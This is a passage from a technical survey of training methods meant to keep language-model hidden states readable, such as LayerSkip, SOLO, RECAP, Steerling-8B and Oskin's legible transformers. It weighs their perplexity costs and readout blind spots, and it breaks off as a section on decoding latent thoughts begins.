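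*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that adding losses through simple classifiers on the hidden layers of very deep image networks can lower performance. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019) had better results in translation. It trained one model with an output classifier after each of its six decoder blocks, all weighted equally, and this model performed about as well as six separate models with one to six blocks. On the largest dataset, the extra classifiers made training only about 1% slower. The purpose was *early exit*, in which a model stops computing partway through its layers when a word is easy to predict.

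*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) applies early exit to the Llama models, with one unembedding shared across layers. On a coding prompt, Llama 1 7B needed 23.45 of its 32 layers on average to reach its final prediction. The readout sometimes changed along the way. At one position it was "range" from layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

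To make predictions settle in earlier layers, LayerSkip randomly skips layers during training, later ones more often, and adds next-word prediction losses at intermediate layers. The loss weights grow roughly with the square of the depth. With the settings for Llama 2 7B, layer 16 has a weight of 24 and the last layer 124, before rescaling. Applying every loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so for this model LayerSkip applies the loss to only every eighth layer at each step, rotating through the layers.

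They trained four existing models further in this way. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Middle-layer perplexity, before → after | Final-layer perplexity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 46.0 → 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 55.2 → 53.7% |
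| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 66.5 → 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 | 31.2 → 24.8% |

The middle layers get much better at predicting the next word, and the final perplexity barely changes or even falls. Exam scores still drop, with Llama 3 8B falling from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8k. Measuring only perplexity would therefore have missed most of the loss in capability. Some of the drop may come from the new training text, because the "before" models had no further training.

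Elhoushi and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and tracked its middle layer. Without the intermediate losses, the middle layer's perplexity rose sharply as the final layer's fell. They suggest that this is why the Llama 3 models start from such high values, since Llama 3 had about four times as much training text as Llama 2. If so, the longer developers train a model, the worse the plain logit lens will predict the next word from its middle layers. But a layer can predict the next word badly and still be readable. For example, its perplexity is high if its top word is "France" when the next word is "Paris".

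### Separate modules that share one vocabulary

In LayerSkip, the early layers still learn from the final loss as well. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, remove that influence. They cut models with 24 layers into two or four modules and block all gradients between them, so each module learns only from its own next-word loss. Every module except the last has a temporary head, made of two extra transformer layers and a normalisation, which leads to a read-only copy of the model's unembedding:

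scores(k) = τ(k) × U · head(k)(h(k))

Here h(k) is the output of module k, and τ(k) is a learned number that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Only the loss at the end of the network updates U.

The goal was to train models using less memory. Ordinary training must keep each layer's intermediate results in memory until the gradient comes back from the layers above, whereas an isolated module can discard them immediately. For a model spread over eight processors, this reduced the peak memory for those results from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes.

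Yin and colleagues normally discard the heads after training, but keeping them lets the model predict the next word at the end of every module. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and four modules, perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 28.20 after six layers, 24.83 after twelve, 24.17 after eighteen and 23.59 at the end. The first six layers and their head do about as well as an ordinarily trained model with 340 million parameters. On a sample passage, each later module changed only a few of the predicted words, most often ones that depended on something mentioned earlier.

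The top word at the exits matched the top word at an ordinary model's final layer 71% to 75% of the time. When the logit lens was applied to the ordinary model's middle layers, its top word matched only 16% to 51% of the time. This comparison favours SOLO, because its exits pass through two trained layers before the unembedding, while the logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the state.

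In a test on models with 40 million parameters, Yin and colleagues bypassed the heads and applied each model's final unembedding directly to the output of each module. They compared the top word with the logit lens readout of an ordinary model at the same depth. The two agreed about 60% to 75% of the time from the first module on when the modules shared an unembedding, but about 10% to 25% of the time until the last module when each module had its own. These figures are evidence that the states use the vocabulary's coordinates, but they don't show that the states predict the next word well, because the comparison is with a readout from the middle of a network.

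### Why private matrices leave the states unreadable

Suppose a module in the four-token toy model rotates the state (2, 1) by a quarter turn, to (−1, 2). A private matrix can rotate its token vectors in the same way, so that "run" becomes (−1, 1) and still scores 1 + 2 = 3. All four scores stay the same, and so does the loss. Training with private matrices therefore does not favor one orientation over another, and the model's own unembedding may not fit the orientation that results.

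With the shared matrix U, the token vectors stay where they are. The turned state gives "dog" the highest score, so if the next word is "run", the loss goes up. The gradient pushes the module back towards coordinates that U can decode.

Yin and colleagues tested this by giving each module a differently rotated copy of the same unembedding. The copies contain the same information, yet the final perplexity of the 40-million-parameter model rose by 13.3 when the heads had no layers of their own, and by 7.4 when they had two. Even a random matrix worked better if all the heads shared it, by 12.0 and 4.2 points. Each module adds to the state it receives, so it inherits the coordinates of the modules before it. If its head needs different coordinates, it must use some of its capacity to translate between them.

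But sharing a matrix was not enough. When all the heads used the frozen unembedding matrix of an already trained ordinary model, the modules' outputs were about as hard to decode directly as when each head had its own matrix. This may be because the two layers in each head can learn their own translation. Yin and colleagues conclude that the shared matrix has to be trained together with the modules.

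### What SOLO's perplexity cost measures

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Two modules | Four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 (+3.6%) | 31.19 (+11.2%) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 (+3.1%) | 23.59 (+9.2%) |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 (+3.1%) | 22.21 (+6.1%) |

These are perplexities on WikiText after training on 15 billion tokens. With two modules, average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed within half a point of ordinary training, and with four it stayed within 0.9 points. The heads also add 11% to 13% to training computation with two modules, and considerably more with four.

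Some or all of the extra perplexity in the table could come from blocking gradients between layers, rather than from making the layers readable. In ordinary training, layer 6 can learn to prepare something that only layer 20 will need, but in SOLO it can't, because no gradient from layer 20 reaches it.

The models with private matrices help separate the two effects because their modules are as isolated as those in the models with a shared matrix. Their perplexity was 0.42 to 0.60 points higher than that of the matching shared-matrix models, so among isolated networks, the more readable ones also predicted text better.

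Another experiment, which varied the number of layers in the heads, does suggest that making states readable worsens prediction. When the heads had no layers, each module's output had to predict the next word directly through U, and models with four modules had a perplexity 8.6% to 13.5% higher than with ordinary training. With three layers in each head, the gap shrank to between 2.7% and 5.2%. Making a state readable through a small trained network seems to worsen prediction less than making it readable directly. Measuring the effect of readability alone would require training a model from scratch with the same exits but with the gradients left connected.

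### The readout blind spot

Even if a developer accepts the trade-off and applies the loss at every step, through the right matrix, the loss can still leave part of the state unconstrained. Sharma and Vu (2026) found this in looped models in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*. Developers train some looped models, such as the Ouro models, with a next-word loss after every pass through the layers (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026, *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*). The model decodes the state after each pass into a prediction and also uses it as input to the next pass.

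Because the readout starts with a normalisation, the states (2, 1) and (20, 10) both become (1.26, 0.63) and give the same scores and the same loss. In general, for any positive number α,

norm(αh) = norm(h), so Loss(αh) = Loss(h)

As α varies, the left side of the second equation stays constant, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative at α = 1 is the gradient of the loss multiplied entry by entry with h and added up:

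∇Loss(h) · h = 0

The gradient is therefore always at right angles to the state. At (2, 1), it can only point along (−1, 2) or in the opposite direction. It can turn the state, but it has no component that would make it longer or shorter. (Real normalisations add a tiny constant before dividing, so the result is very slightly inexact.)

The next pass, however, does depend on the length. In these models a pass adds an update b to the state, and b depends almost entirely on the state's direction. If the state has length s and direction u, then for large s

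new length ≈ s + (part of b along u)

change in direction ≈ (part of b at right angles to u) / s

If b keeps having a positive part along u, the state grows with every pass, and the loss at that pass does not directly penalize this growth. Losses at later passes depend on the length indirectly, but this dependence also shrinks in proportion to 1/s. Growth makes later passes less useful because an update of the same size turns a longer state less. An update of length 10 at right angles to the state turns it by 45 degrees if the state has length 10, but by about 0.06 degrees if it has length 10,000.

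Whether the states grow depends on what the model learns, so Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 and 129 million parameters on WikiText-103. Each model ran its layers four times without normalising the state between passes. A "raw" readout applies the output matrix without normalising the state first.

| Loss applied | Readout | Final length (44M / 129M) | Perplexity (44M / 129M) |
|---|---|---|---|
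| Last pass only | Normalised | 5,674 / 5,997 | 5.40 / 4.88 |
| Every pass | Normalised | 39,207 / 56,051 | 6.04 / 5.35 |
| Every pass | Raw | 44 / 77 | 5.38 / 4.92 |
| Every pass | Raw, but normalised at the last pass | 57 / 83 | 5.42 / 4.93 |
| Every pass, plus a penalty on length | Normalised | 17 / 22 | 5.44 / 4.91 |

With normalised readouts, a loss at every pass produced states that were, on average, several times longer than those produced by a loss at the last pass alone. The average length varies a lot between training runs, and a minority of tokens dominates it. In one run of the smaller model, the mean length was 63,347 and the median was 2,986.

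The remedies that worked either make some loss depend on the state's length or stop the length from carrying over between passes. A raw readout does the first, and so does a small penalty on the average squared size of the states. Since the penalty works with the normalised readout left in place, the improvement can't be due only to other effects of a raw readout. Ouro does the second by normalising the state between passes. Changing only the relative weights of the losses at different passes left the lengths in the thousands, as expected from the derivation. The measured gradients are also consistent with it. About 5% to 7% of the gradient from a raw readout lay along the state's length, compared with around a hundred-millionth for a normalised one.

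Sharma and Vu tested whether the extra length mattered to the finished models by clamping it. After each later pass, they rescaled each token's state to its length after the first pass, both for the readout and for the next pass. In the models with normalised readouts, this cut the final length to 40% of its former value in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one, but raised cross-entropy by only 0.0004 and 0.0005. The uncontrolled growth therefore held almost no information needed for prediction. The clamp preserved the length from the first pass, including any differences between tokens, so the test does not show whether that length carries information.

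The growth had already harmed the model during training. On a smaller sample of text, the 44-million-parameter model with normalised readouts had a perplexity of 5.58 after one pass and 5.59 after four, so three quarters of its computation did not improve its predictions. With raw readouts, perplexity improved from 5.14 to 4.94. Clamping a finished model can't recover this difference, because the weights have already adapted to states that barely change direction.

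The evidence for runaway growth comes only from these two small models, but the derivation also holds in a larger one. When Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of the published Ouro 1.4B by factors from 0.1 to 10, the loss stayed practically the same. The derivation also applies to the exits in LayerSkip, where the shared head begins with a normalisation. At any pass, a state of length 20 and one of length 50,000 in the same direction would have produced the same list of top words, so the readout was incomplete because it left out the state's length, even though every pass had its own loss.

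### Does an early answer reveal the reasoning or replace it?

All these losses reward a middle layer for predicting the next word, but an overseer may want to know how the model arrives at it. For the prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a middle layer might give "France" a probability of 60% and "Paris" 30%. The loss at that layer is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. If training raises "Paris" to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. The readout then shows the answer at an earlier layer, but it no longer shows "France", the step that led to it.

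The tuned lens also favours the answer, but fitting it leaves the state unchanged, so a different lens could still find "France" there. Deep supervision changes the state itself. The model might work out the country in an earlier layer, or keep it in directions that have little effect on the scores. It might also learn to go directly from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, leaving no intermediate step to read. The loss is equally low in all these cases.

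Deep supervision should therefore make the top words more likely to omit a concept that later layers use, unless that concept is itself the next word. The heads in SOLO may weaken the effect, because a module can pass on "France" and leave the two layers of its head to turn that into "Paris". The exit would then show "Paris", and only a direct reading of the module's output could show "France".

There is some evidence that early losses put more of the upcoming text into a model's states. Suleymanzade and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 1B with its LayerSkip version by training linear probes to predict the next three tokens from each layer. The LayerSkip version did better for all three positions on all five benchmarks, although its layers had been trained to predict only the next token. When a model writes out its reasoning, the upcoming text includes the intermediate steps, so the early layers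 are anticipating words that the overseer will soon read anyway. We can't infer from this result what happens to steps that the model never writes down.

Other work suggests that some of this content doesn't translate easily into single words. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a model whose internal units are mostly either on or off, so a person can check what each one responds to. Most of the feed-forward units had a clear trigger, but only about half of them added something to the state that decoded into a recognisable category of words. The others included the more abstract concepts, which became readable as tokens only in the last layers. Oskin had earlier tried to tie the output of attention directly to the vocabulary, but the output collapsed into favouring the same words whatever the context. Favouring common words is an easy way to lower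 a next-word loss. The exits in SOLO and LayerSkip have far too low a perplexity to have collapsed like this, but they might still have lost some of the abstract content.

If early prediction displaces intermediate steps, performance should drop most on tasks that need many steps. LayerSkip's lower mathematics score fits this, as does a result from *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* (Luo and Specia, 2024), which fine-tuned Llama models to combine the predictions of the last few layers into one answer. Combining three or four layers worked best overall. Including more helped on easy science questions but hurt on GSM8k. Neither result is strong evidence, because LayerSkip also changed the training text, and the earlier layers in the combined models may simply have made worse predictions.

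A better test would compare two models that differ only in their intermediate losses. Researchers could give both the same two-step questions, look for the unwritten step with the Jacobian lens, and swap it for another to see whether the answer changes. None of these studies did this. They mostly report how well the exits predict the next word, which improves whether the intermediate step remains elsewhere in the model or disappears.

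The conflict arises because every layer has the same target. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) avoids it in image recognition by arranging the concepts in a hierarchy and training a different hidden layer to predict each one. In the Eiffel Tower example, a middle layer would learn to predict "France" and the last layer "Paris". But this requires someone to know and label the intermediate steps beforehand, which nobody has done for most of the text a language model learns from.

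## Can chosen facts and concepts be kept readable by training?

A next-word loss at every layer does not reward a model for keeping an intermediate step such as "France" readable. Developers can choose what should stay readable and add a loss for it. Three projects from 2026 do this, and they differ in how much of the model they constrain. RECAP trains small extra predictors on one hidden layer and leaves the architecture unchanged. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, splits the last hidden state into concepts before every prediction. Oskin's legible transformers replace the units inside every layer with ones meant to be either on or off. In each case, a network could satisfy the new loss without making anything readable, so much of the work went into preventing this.

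### Extra predictors for chosen words

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, developed RECAP after an audit of written explanations of hidden states found many false claims in them. The name stands for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. During training, a linear head reads the hidden state at one layer and predicts some designated content. The model and the head together minimise

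L = L(next word) + w × L(head)

The gradient of the second term passes through the head into the layers below it, so these layers learn to keep the content in a form that a linear readout can recover. The weight w sets how much this term counts relative to next-word prediction.

In the main experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M further on 500 million tokens, with heads on layer 6 of 12. One head predicted which of a set of common content words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Another predicted which of these words was eight tokens back. The labels come from the text without annotation, but an overseer could also get the same facts by reading the text. The experiment therefore tests whether training can keep chosen content readable, but not whether it can expose a step that the model never writes down.

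The head and the model train together, so a head's success might depend on how the two have adapted to each other. Dingeto therefore measures readability without the heads, by fitting new linear probes to hidden states from held-out text and testing them on a separate part of that text. The AUC in the table is the chance that such a probe gives a higher score to a passage containing the word than to one without it.

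| Designated words | Loss for presence | w | Added next-word loss (nats) | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 words, the best version raises perplexity by about 1%. Over three training runs, the 95% interval for the added loss runs from −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, though part of this rise may be due to w, which was also ten times as large. Some increase is likely because the state has only 768 numbers. If each of 512 yes-or-no facts had its own direction at right angles to the others, they would take up two thirds of the space.

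### How a head can succeed without reading anything

The plain version of the loss failed completely at 512 words. The head's loss fell during training, but newly trained probes found no additional information in the hidden states. Because most of the words are rare, the head had learned to predict "absent" every time.

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of passages. A head that ignores the hidden state and always gives the word a probability of 2% has an average loss of

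−0.02 × ln 0.02 − 0.98 × ln 0.98 = 0.098

Even a perfect reading of the state could lower this loss by only another 0.098, so training puts little pressure on the model to rearrange its layers. The balanced loss multiplies the loss on passages that contain the word by 1/0.02 = 50. The best constant guess is then close to 50%, with a loss of about 1.37, so making the word readable can lower the loss 14 times as much.

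Naming the word eight tokens back has no such shortcut, because a constant guess is usually wrong. With 64 words, fresh probes could still name the word 95% of the time at w = 0.03, where any harm to the model's performance was too small to measure. With the plain loss, readability of a word's presence had already fallen back to about the control's level at w = 0.3, a weight ten times larger. The head's prediction task can therefore matter more than the weight the developer gives it.

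Dingeto also tried a loss that needs no labels. It pulls each hidden state towards the version that a reader can reconstruct from its own description of the state. In the four-token toy model, a reader that recovers only the first number would reconstruct (2, 1) as (2, 0). Moving the state towards (2, 0) makes the reconstruction more accurate by erasing the second number. In small models trained on template stories, the loss also removed details that probes had been able to read, at every strength tested, while perplexity stayed the same. Labels from outside the model prevent this, since erasing a labelled fact increases the loss. With RECAP, fresh probes read the designated details of these stories perfectly, and language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats. The probes could not read details that a story mentioned only later, which suggests that the method doesn't create false readings.

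### The content fades and the model may not need it

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, for example to make it a chat assistant. Dingeto imitated this by removing the heads and fine-tuning on ordinary text.

| Fine-tuning steps without heads | AUC for presence | Correct word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99.1% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18.0% |
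| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 16.9% |
| Model never trained with heads, after 2,000 | 0.77–0.79 | 13.6% |

New text from the original training collection had the same effect, so the change of subject matter was not the cause. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved much more. After 2,000 steps the AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, and probes named the word correctly 89% of the time. To keep the content readable, a developer would have to apply some form of the extra loss throughout every later stage of training.

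Dingeto fitted new probes at every checkpoint in the fine-tuning experiment and they still failed, so this is a worse problem than a probe going out of date. In the story models, the accuracy of a probe fitted once fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a linear map between old and new states, fitted without labels, restored it, so the information was still there in different coordinates.

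RECAP did not make words without a head easier to read. Dingeto tested probes on the next 64 words in the frequency ranking, and they distinguished present words from absent ones with an AUC of 0.66 in the RECAP model and 0.70 in the control, a difference within chance. RECAP therefore helps only with content that a developer thought of in advance, so it would not make an unanticipated plan easier to read.

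The designated content also seems to play almost no part in the model's behaviour. Dingeto reports that patching the hidden state at the chosen layer changed behaviour by only about 0.003, and concludes that RECAP certifies what a state stores but not what the model uses. This is weak evidence on its own, because Dingeto mentions the result in passing and doesn't describe the procedure. But the result is plausible for this kind of content. If a later layer needs to know whether a word occurred recently, attention can look back at the word itself, so an extra copy in layer 6 is superfluous. The copy's rapid fading also suggests that it was not important for predicting text, since the next-word loss would otherwise have favoured keeping it.

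### Concepts in the path of the prediction

A RECAP head reads the state, but the rest of the network can ignore what it reads. A *concept bottleneck* instead puts the readable content between the input and the answer. In the original 2020 design, a classifier predicts a set of human-labelled concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that no fixed list can capture everything in the input. A 2024 version for generative models added unlabelled concepts to capture the rest, and Steerling-8B applies this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters.

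The first obstacle was labelling the training data. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model tag each one with its topic, purpose, tone and so on. They grouped the resulting 500 million or so tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages. To check the concept names, they showed people only the words most characteristic of a concept and asked how well various names fitted. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names taken from similar concepts. The check covered only a sample, so some of the 33,000 names may still be poor, but people generally find them meaningful.

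Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text a block at a time. Its concept module sits between the last layer and the unembedding. Two small networks read the final hidden state h and give every known and unknown concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up:

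known part k = sum of activation × vector over the known concepts

unknown part u = sum of activation × vector over the unknown concepts

residual r = h − k − u

The unembedding then receives k + u + r. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with this sum, so the score also splits into three parts. In the toy model, suppose the known concept "animal" has the vector (1, 0) and an activation of 0.9, and an unknown concept has the vector (1, 1) and an activation of 0.8. For the state (2, 1), the residual is (0.3, 0.2).

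| Token | From "animal" | From the unknown concept | From the residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| run | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| the | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −2 |

The scores are the same as without the module, and would be for any choice of concepts, because the residual contains whatever the concepts leave out. If both activations were zero, the residual would be (2, 1) and the decomposition would still be exact. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the architecture alone therefore guarantees very little, and they rely on training to move the prediction out of the residual and into the concepts.

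### Four losses for one bottleneck

The first loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the masked tokens, computed from the recombined state. During training, the module randomly drops the residual, so the model learns to predict without depending on it.

The second compares the known concepts with the labels. A label applies to a passage and doesn't indicate which token expresses the concept, so the loss first combines the activations k(t) of all the masked tokens t in the passage:

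probability that the concept is present = 1 − product of (1 − k(t))

If two tokens have activations of 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. One token with a high activation is enough to match a positive label.

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the concepts that the labels say are present. Finally, an independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. These last two losses adjust only the network that produces the unknown concepts. The total is

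L = L(text) + λ₁ L(labels) + λ₂ L(reconstruction) + λ₃ L(independence)

None of these terms stops a known concept from encoding more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The module would still calculate the concept's effect on the scores correctly, but a person reading "sports" would miss part of the reason for that effect. To discourage this *concept leakage*, the researchers begin training with the labelled concepts in place of the model's own estimates, then use the estimates more and more as the estimates improve.

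### How much do the named concepts explain?

On held-out text, concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in Steerling-8B, and the residual accounts for the rest. This percentage is based on the absolute sizes of the contributions and counts known and unknown concepts together. For "run" in the toy example, the same measure gives (0.9 + 1.6)/3 = 83%, although only 30% comes from a named concept. The 87.6% is therefore an upper limit on the known concepts' share. The unknown concepts far outnumber the known ones, and each stays unlabelled until somebody works out what it represents.

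The evidence that the names fit the vectors is better. Madsen and colleagues projected the vectors for the known concepts onto the vocabulary and had a language model judge whether the top tokens matched each concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No loss rewards this match directly, so the rating is a good sign that the vectors have the intended meaning.

Developers can also use the vectors to change the output, since changing a concept's activation changes the scores by a known amount. This can have odd side effects. Subtracting the concept of academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of words about publishing, as intended, but raised those of "problem" and "breakpoints", whose token vectors happen to point the other way. Madsen and colleagues now subtract the concept's contribution only from tokens whose scores it raises.

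The main limitation for an overseer is that the module reads the last hidden state, which is already the easiest one to decode in an ordinary model, while the layers below it have no such structure. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the module might show that concepts related to French cities raised the score of "Paris", but it would not show "France" if that concept appeared only in a middle layer and had gone by the end. Madsen and colleagues promise an account of which concepts contribute to an output, and they explicitly do not promise an understanding of the whole model.

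Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a respectable result, but the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text.

Madsen and colleagues did train matched pairs of smaller models with and without the module. They conclude that the module shifts the curve of loss against computing power by a small, fixed amount, and that the penalty does not grow with scale. Loss fell somewhat faster with the module than without it, which they attribute to a handicap in the smallest models. The list of concepts stays the same size, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The trend is encouraging, but we can't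 tell from it how much of the penalty remains at 8 billion parameters, because the curve is steeper as a result of the small models' poor start. Steerling-8B's final loss was 2.72 nats, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

### Why tying attention to the vocabulary failed

The approach in *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) needs no list of concepts. The paper also explains why the earlier attempt to tie the output of attention to the vocabulary collapsed into favouring common words.

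When the vector an attention head adds to the hidden state is tied to the token embeddings, the head can lower the loss without responding to the text. In the toy model, a head that always adds (−2, 0) to an empty state gives "the" a probability of 85% regardless of the text. If "the" is the most common word, this lowers the average loss.

One fixed vector is enough for this even in a full-sized vocabulary. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) looks for a single vector d whose scores reproduce the logarithms of the word frequencies:

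U · d ≈ ln(frequency of each word) + constant

It finds that models from several families learn such a direction early in training. A head that writes d at every position can therefore predict word frequencies without using the text. Similarly, RECAP's head predicted "absent" every time.

### Units between 0 and 1

Oskin's solution is to constrain what a unit detects and leave its output free. A unit in an ordinary feed-forward layer can take a wide range of values, and no particular value means "yes" or "no". Oskin passes each detector through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps it between 0 and 1. Pairs of detectors then form logical combinations:

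A and B = A × B

A and not B = A × (1 − B)

If A detects "king" at 0.9 and B detects "France" at 0.8, the first combination is 0.72 and the second is 0.18. The attention heads use the same construction for the information they carry between positions.

A detector that hovers around 0.5 is still hard to interpret, so Oskin adds a crispness penalty, the average of v(1 − v) over many tokens, where v is the detector's value. This is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. With μ for the average of v, the variance is the average of v² minus μ². So

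average of v(1 − v) = μ − average of v²

= μ − (variance + μ²)

= μ(1 − μ) − variance

The penalty can reach zero in two very different ways, as four detectors on four tokens show:

| Detector | Values | μ | Variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Leaning | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| On or off | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
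| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty does not distinguish the third detector, which responds to the text, from the fourth, which does not. Becoming constant is also easier than learning to respond to the text, because the detector doesn't have to find anything worth detecting. A detector that becomes constant is likely to stay that way, because the slope of the sigmoid is v(1 − v), which leaves almost no gradient when v is near 0 or 1.

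When Oskin penalised the feed-forward detectors, only 2% of them were *selective*, meaning that they varied with the text and were close to 0 or 1 most of the time. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 without this penalty.

To rule out constants, Oskin added a variance floor:

floor penalty = average over detectors of max(0, 1 − variance/0.003)

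The penalty is now 1 for a constant detector and 0 for a live one. The share of selective detectors rose to 25% in the feed-forward layers and from 20% to 45% in attention, while LAMBADA perplexity fell to 144. A further version let each feed-forward unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary activation function, but added a growing penalty for doing so. This version gave the best result, with 78% of the feed-forward detectors and 50% of the attention detectors selective.

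These two percentages need careful interpretation. A detector counts as selective if its variance is at least 0.003 and more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The variance floor used in training has the same 0.003 threshold, so training directly optimises part of the measure. Oskin warns that many detectors sit just above the threshold, and that the count can change by tens of points between checkpoints. The average share of values near 0 or 1 is steadier, at about 90%, but a detector that always output 0 would score 100% on it.

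The floor also penalises detectors for rare concepts. A detector that is fully on for a fraction p of tokens and off for the rest has a variance of p(1 − p), which reaches 0.003 only if p is at least about 0.3%. A detector for something that occurs once in a thousand tokens would incur two thirds of the full penalty even if it fired only when it should. An overseer may want such detectors to look for signs of unusual behaviour.

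### Knowing when a unit fires is not knowing its name

A selective unit is clearly either on or off, but a person still has to work out what it responds to, for example by looking at the words that switch it on. In *Legible-by-Construction*, one attention channel responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half of the selective channels sampled in that paper had a clear theme like these.

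The other way is to project what a unit adds to the hidden state onto the vocabulary. In the model with 78% selective detectors, the logit lens gave a recognisable category of words for 38.7% of the feed-forward units. Also accepting matches from a tuned lens raised this to 65.3%, partly because the tuned lens corrects for the changing coordinates of the middle layers and perhaps partly because using two lenses gives two chances to find a match. Among the units with no match in either lens, one group responded to the boundaries between clauses, with words such as "But", "If" and "When".

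Oskin gives the example of the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". Through the logit lens, related words appear only from layer 9 of 12. The tuned lens shows "worst" in layer 3 and "opposite" in layer 5, which suggests that the model looks for an antonym. The early "worst" may come from the lens, since a tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. "Opposite" is better evidence of an intermediate step because it isn't the answer. But Oskin chose the most relevant position in the prompt for each of these readings, and didn't swap "opposite" for another concept to see whether the completion changed.

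### What the on-off units cost, and what one unit does

Oskin describes these models as on a par with a conventional one in quality. The 78% model predicts the last word correctly in 23.2% of LAMBADA passages, with a perplexity of 143. The conventional model in *Legible-by-Construction*, which has the same size and apparently the same training, scores 25.4% with a perplexity of 109. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the two are nearly equal, at 80.9% and 80.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference in accuracy could be chance, but the 31% higher perplexity still suggests that the readable units make prediction worse. All the models have only 125 million parameters, and in earlier versions training broke down at a late stage if more than about half of the feed-forward units were purely logical.

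Oskin also switched off "A and B" units one at a time to test whether the model uses them individually. The loss hardly changed for any of them, but switching them all off together raised it by 0.65 nats. So the model depends on these units as a group, though not on any particular one. To find out why, Oskin switched off a whole layer's "A and B" units and then restored only the few strongest directions of their combined output. In the first layer, four directions brought back 95% of the effect, because many units there are near copies of each other. In layers 9 and 10, it took about 256, so a person who reads one unit correctly there has seen only a small part of the calculation.

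An extra penalty on units that switch on together reduced the median number of units that had to be edited to change one concept from 562 to one at the strongest setting. Explanations of single predictions also became shorter. After "The cat is much bigger", a conventional model's prediction of "than" draws on about 1,200 components. The model with the penalty uses about 15, including units that respond to "longer" and "less" and an attention head that attends to "bigger". But the share of feed-forward detectors that were selective fell from 78% to 62%, and predictions that depend mainly on attention, such as the word after "They will never", still drew on hundreds of components.

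## Does training latent thoughts to be translated into text make them readable?

RECAP and Steerling-8B work only for facts or concepts that somebody has labelled. Latent reasoning has a ready supply of such labels, because methods like Coconut and CODI already learn from written solutions. A developer can therefore train latent thoughts for two purposes at once: to lead to the right answer, and to let a decoder reproduce the written steps. The loss is

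L = L(answer) + w × L(steps)

L(answer) is the cross-entropy of the answer given the question and the thoughts. L(steps) is the cross-entropy of the written steps given the thoughts, and w is its weight. As with RECAP's heads, L(steps) trains the model as well as the decoder. The methods differ mainly in what decodes the thoughts and how much other input it receives.

### One thought for each written step

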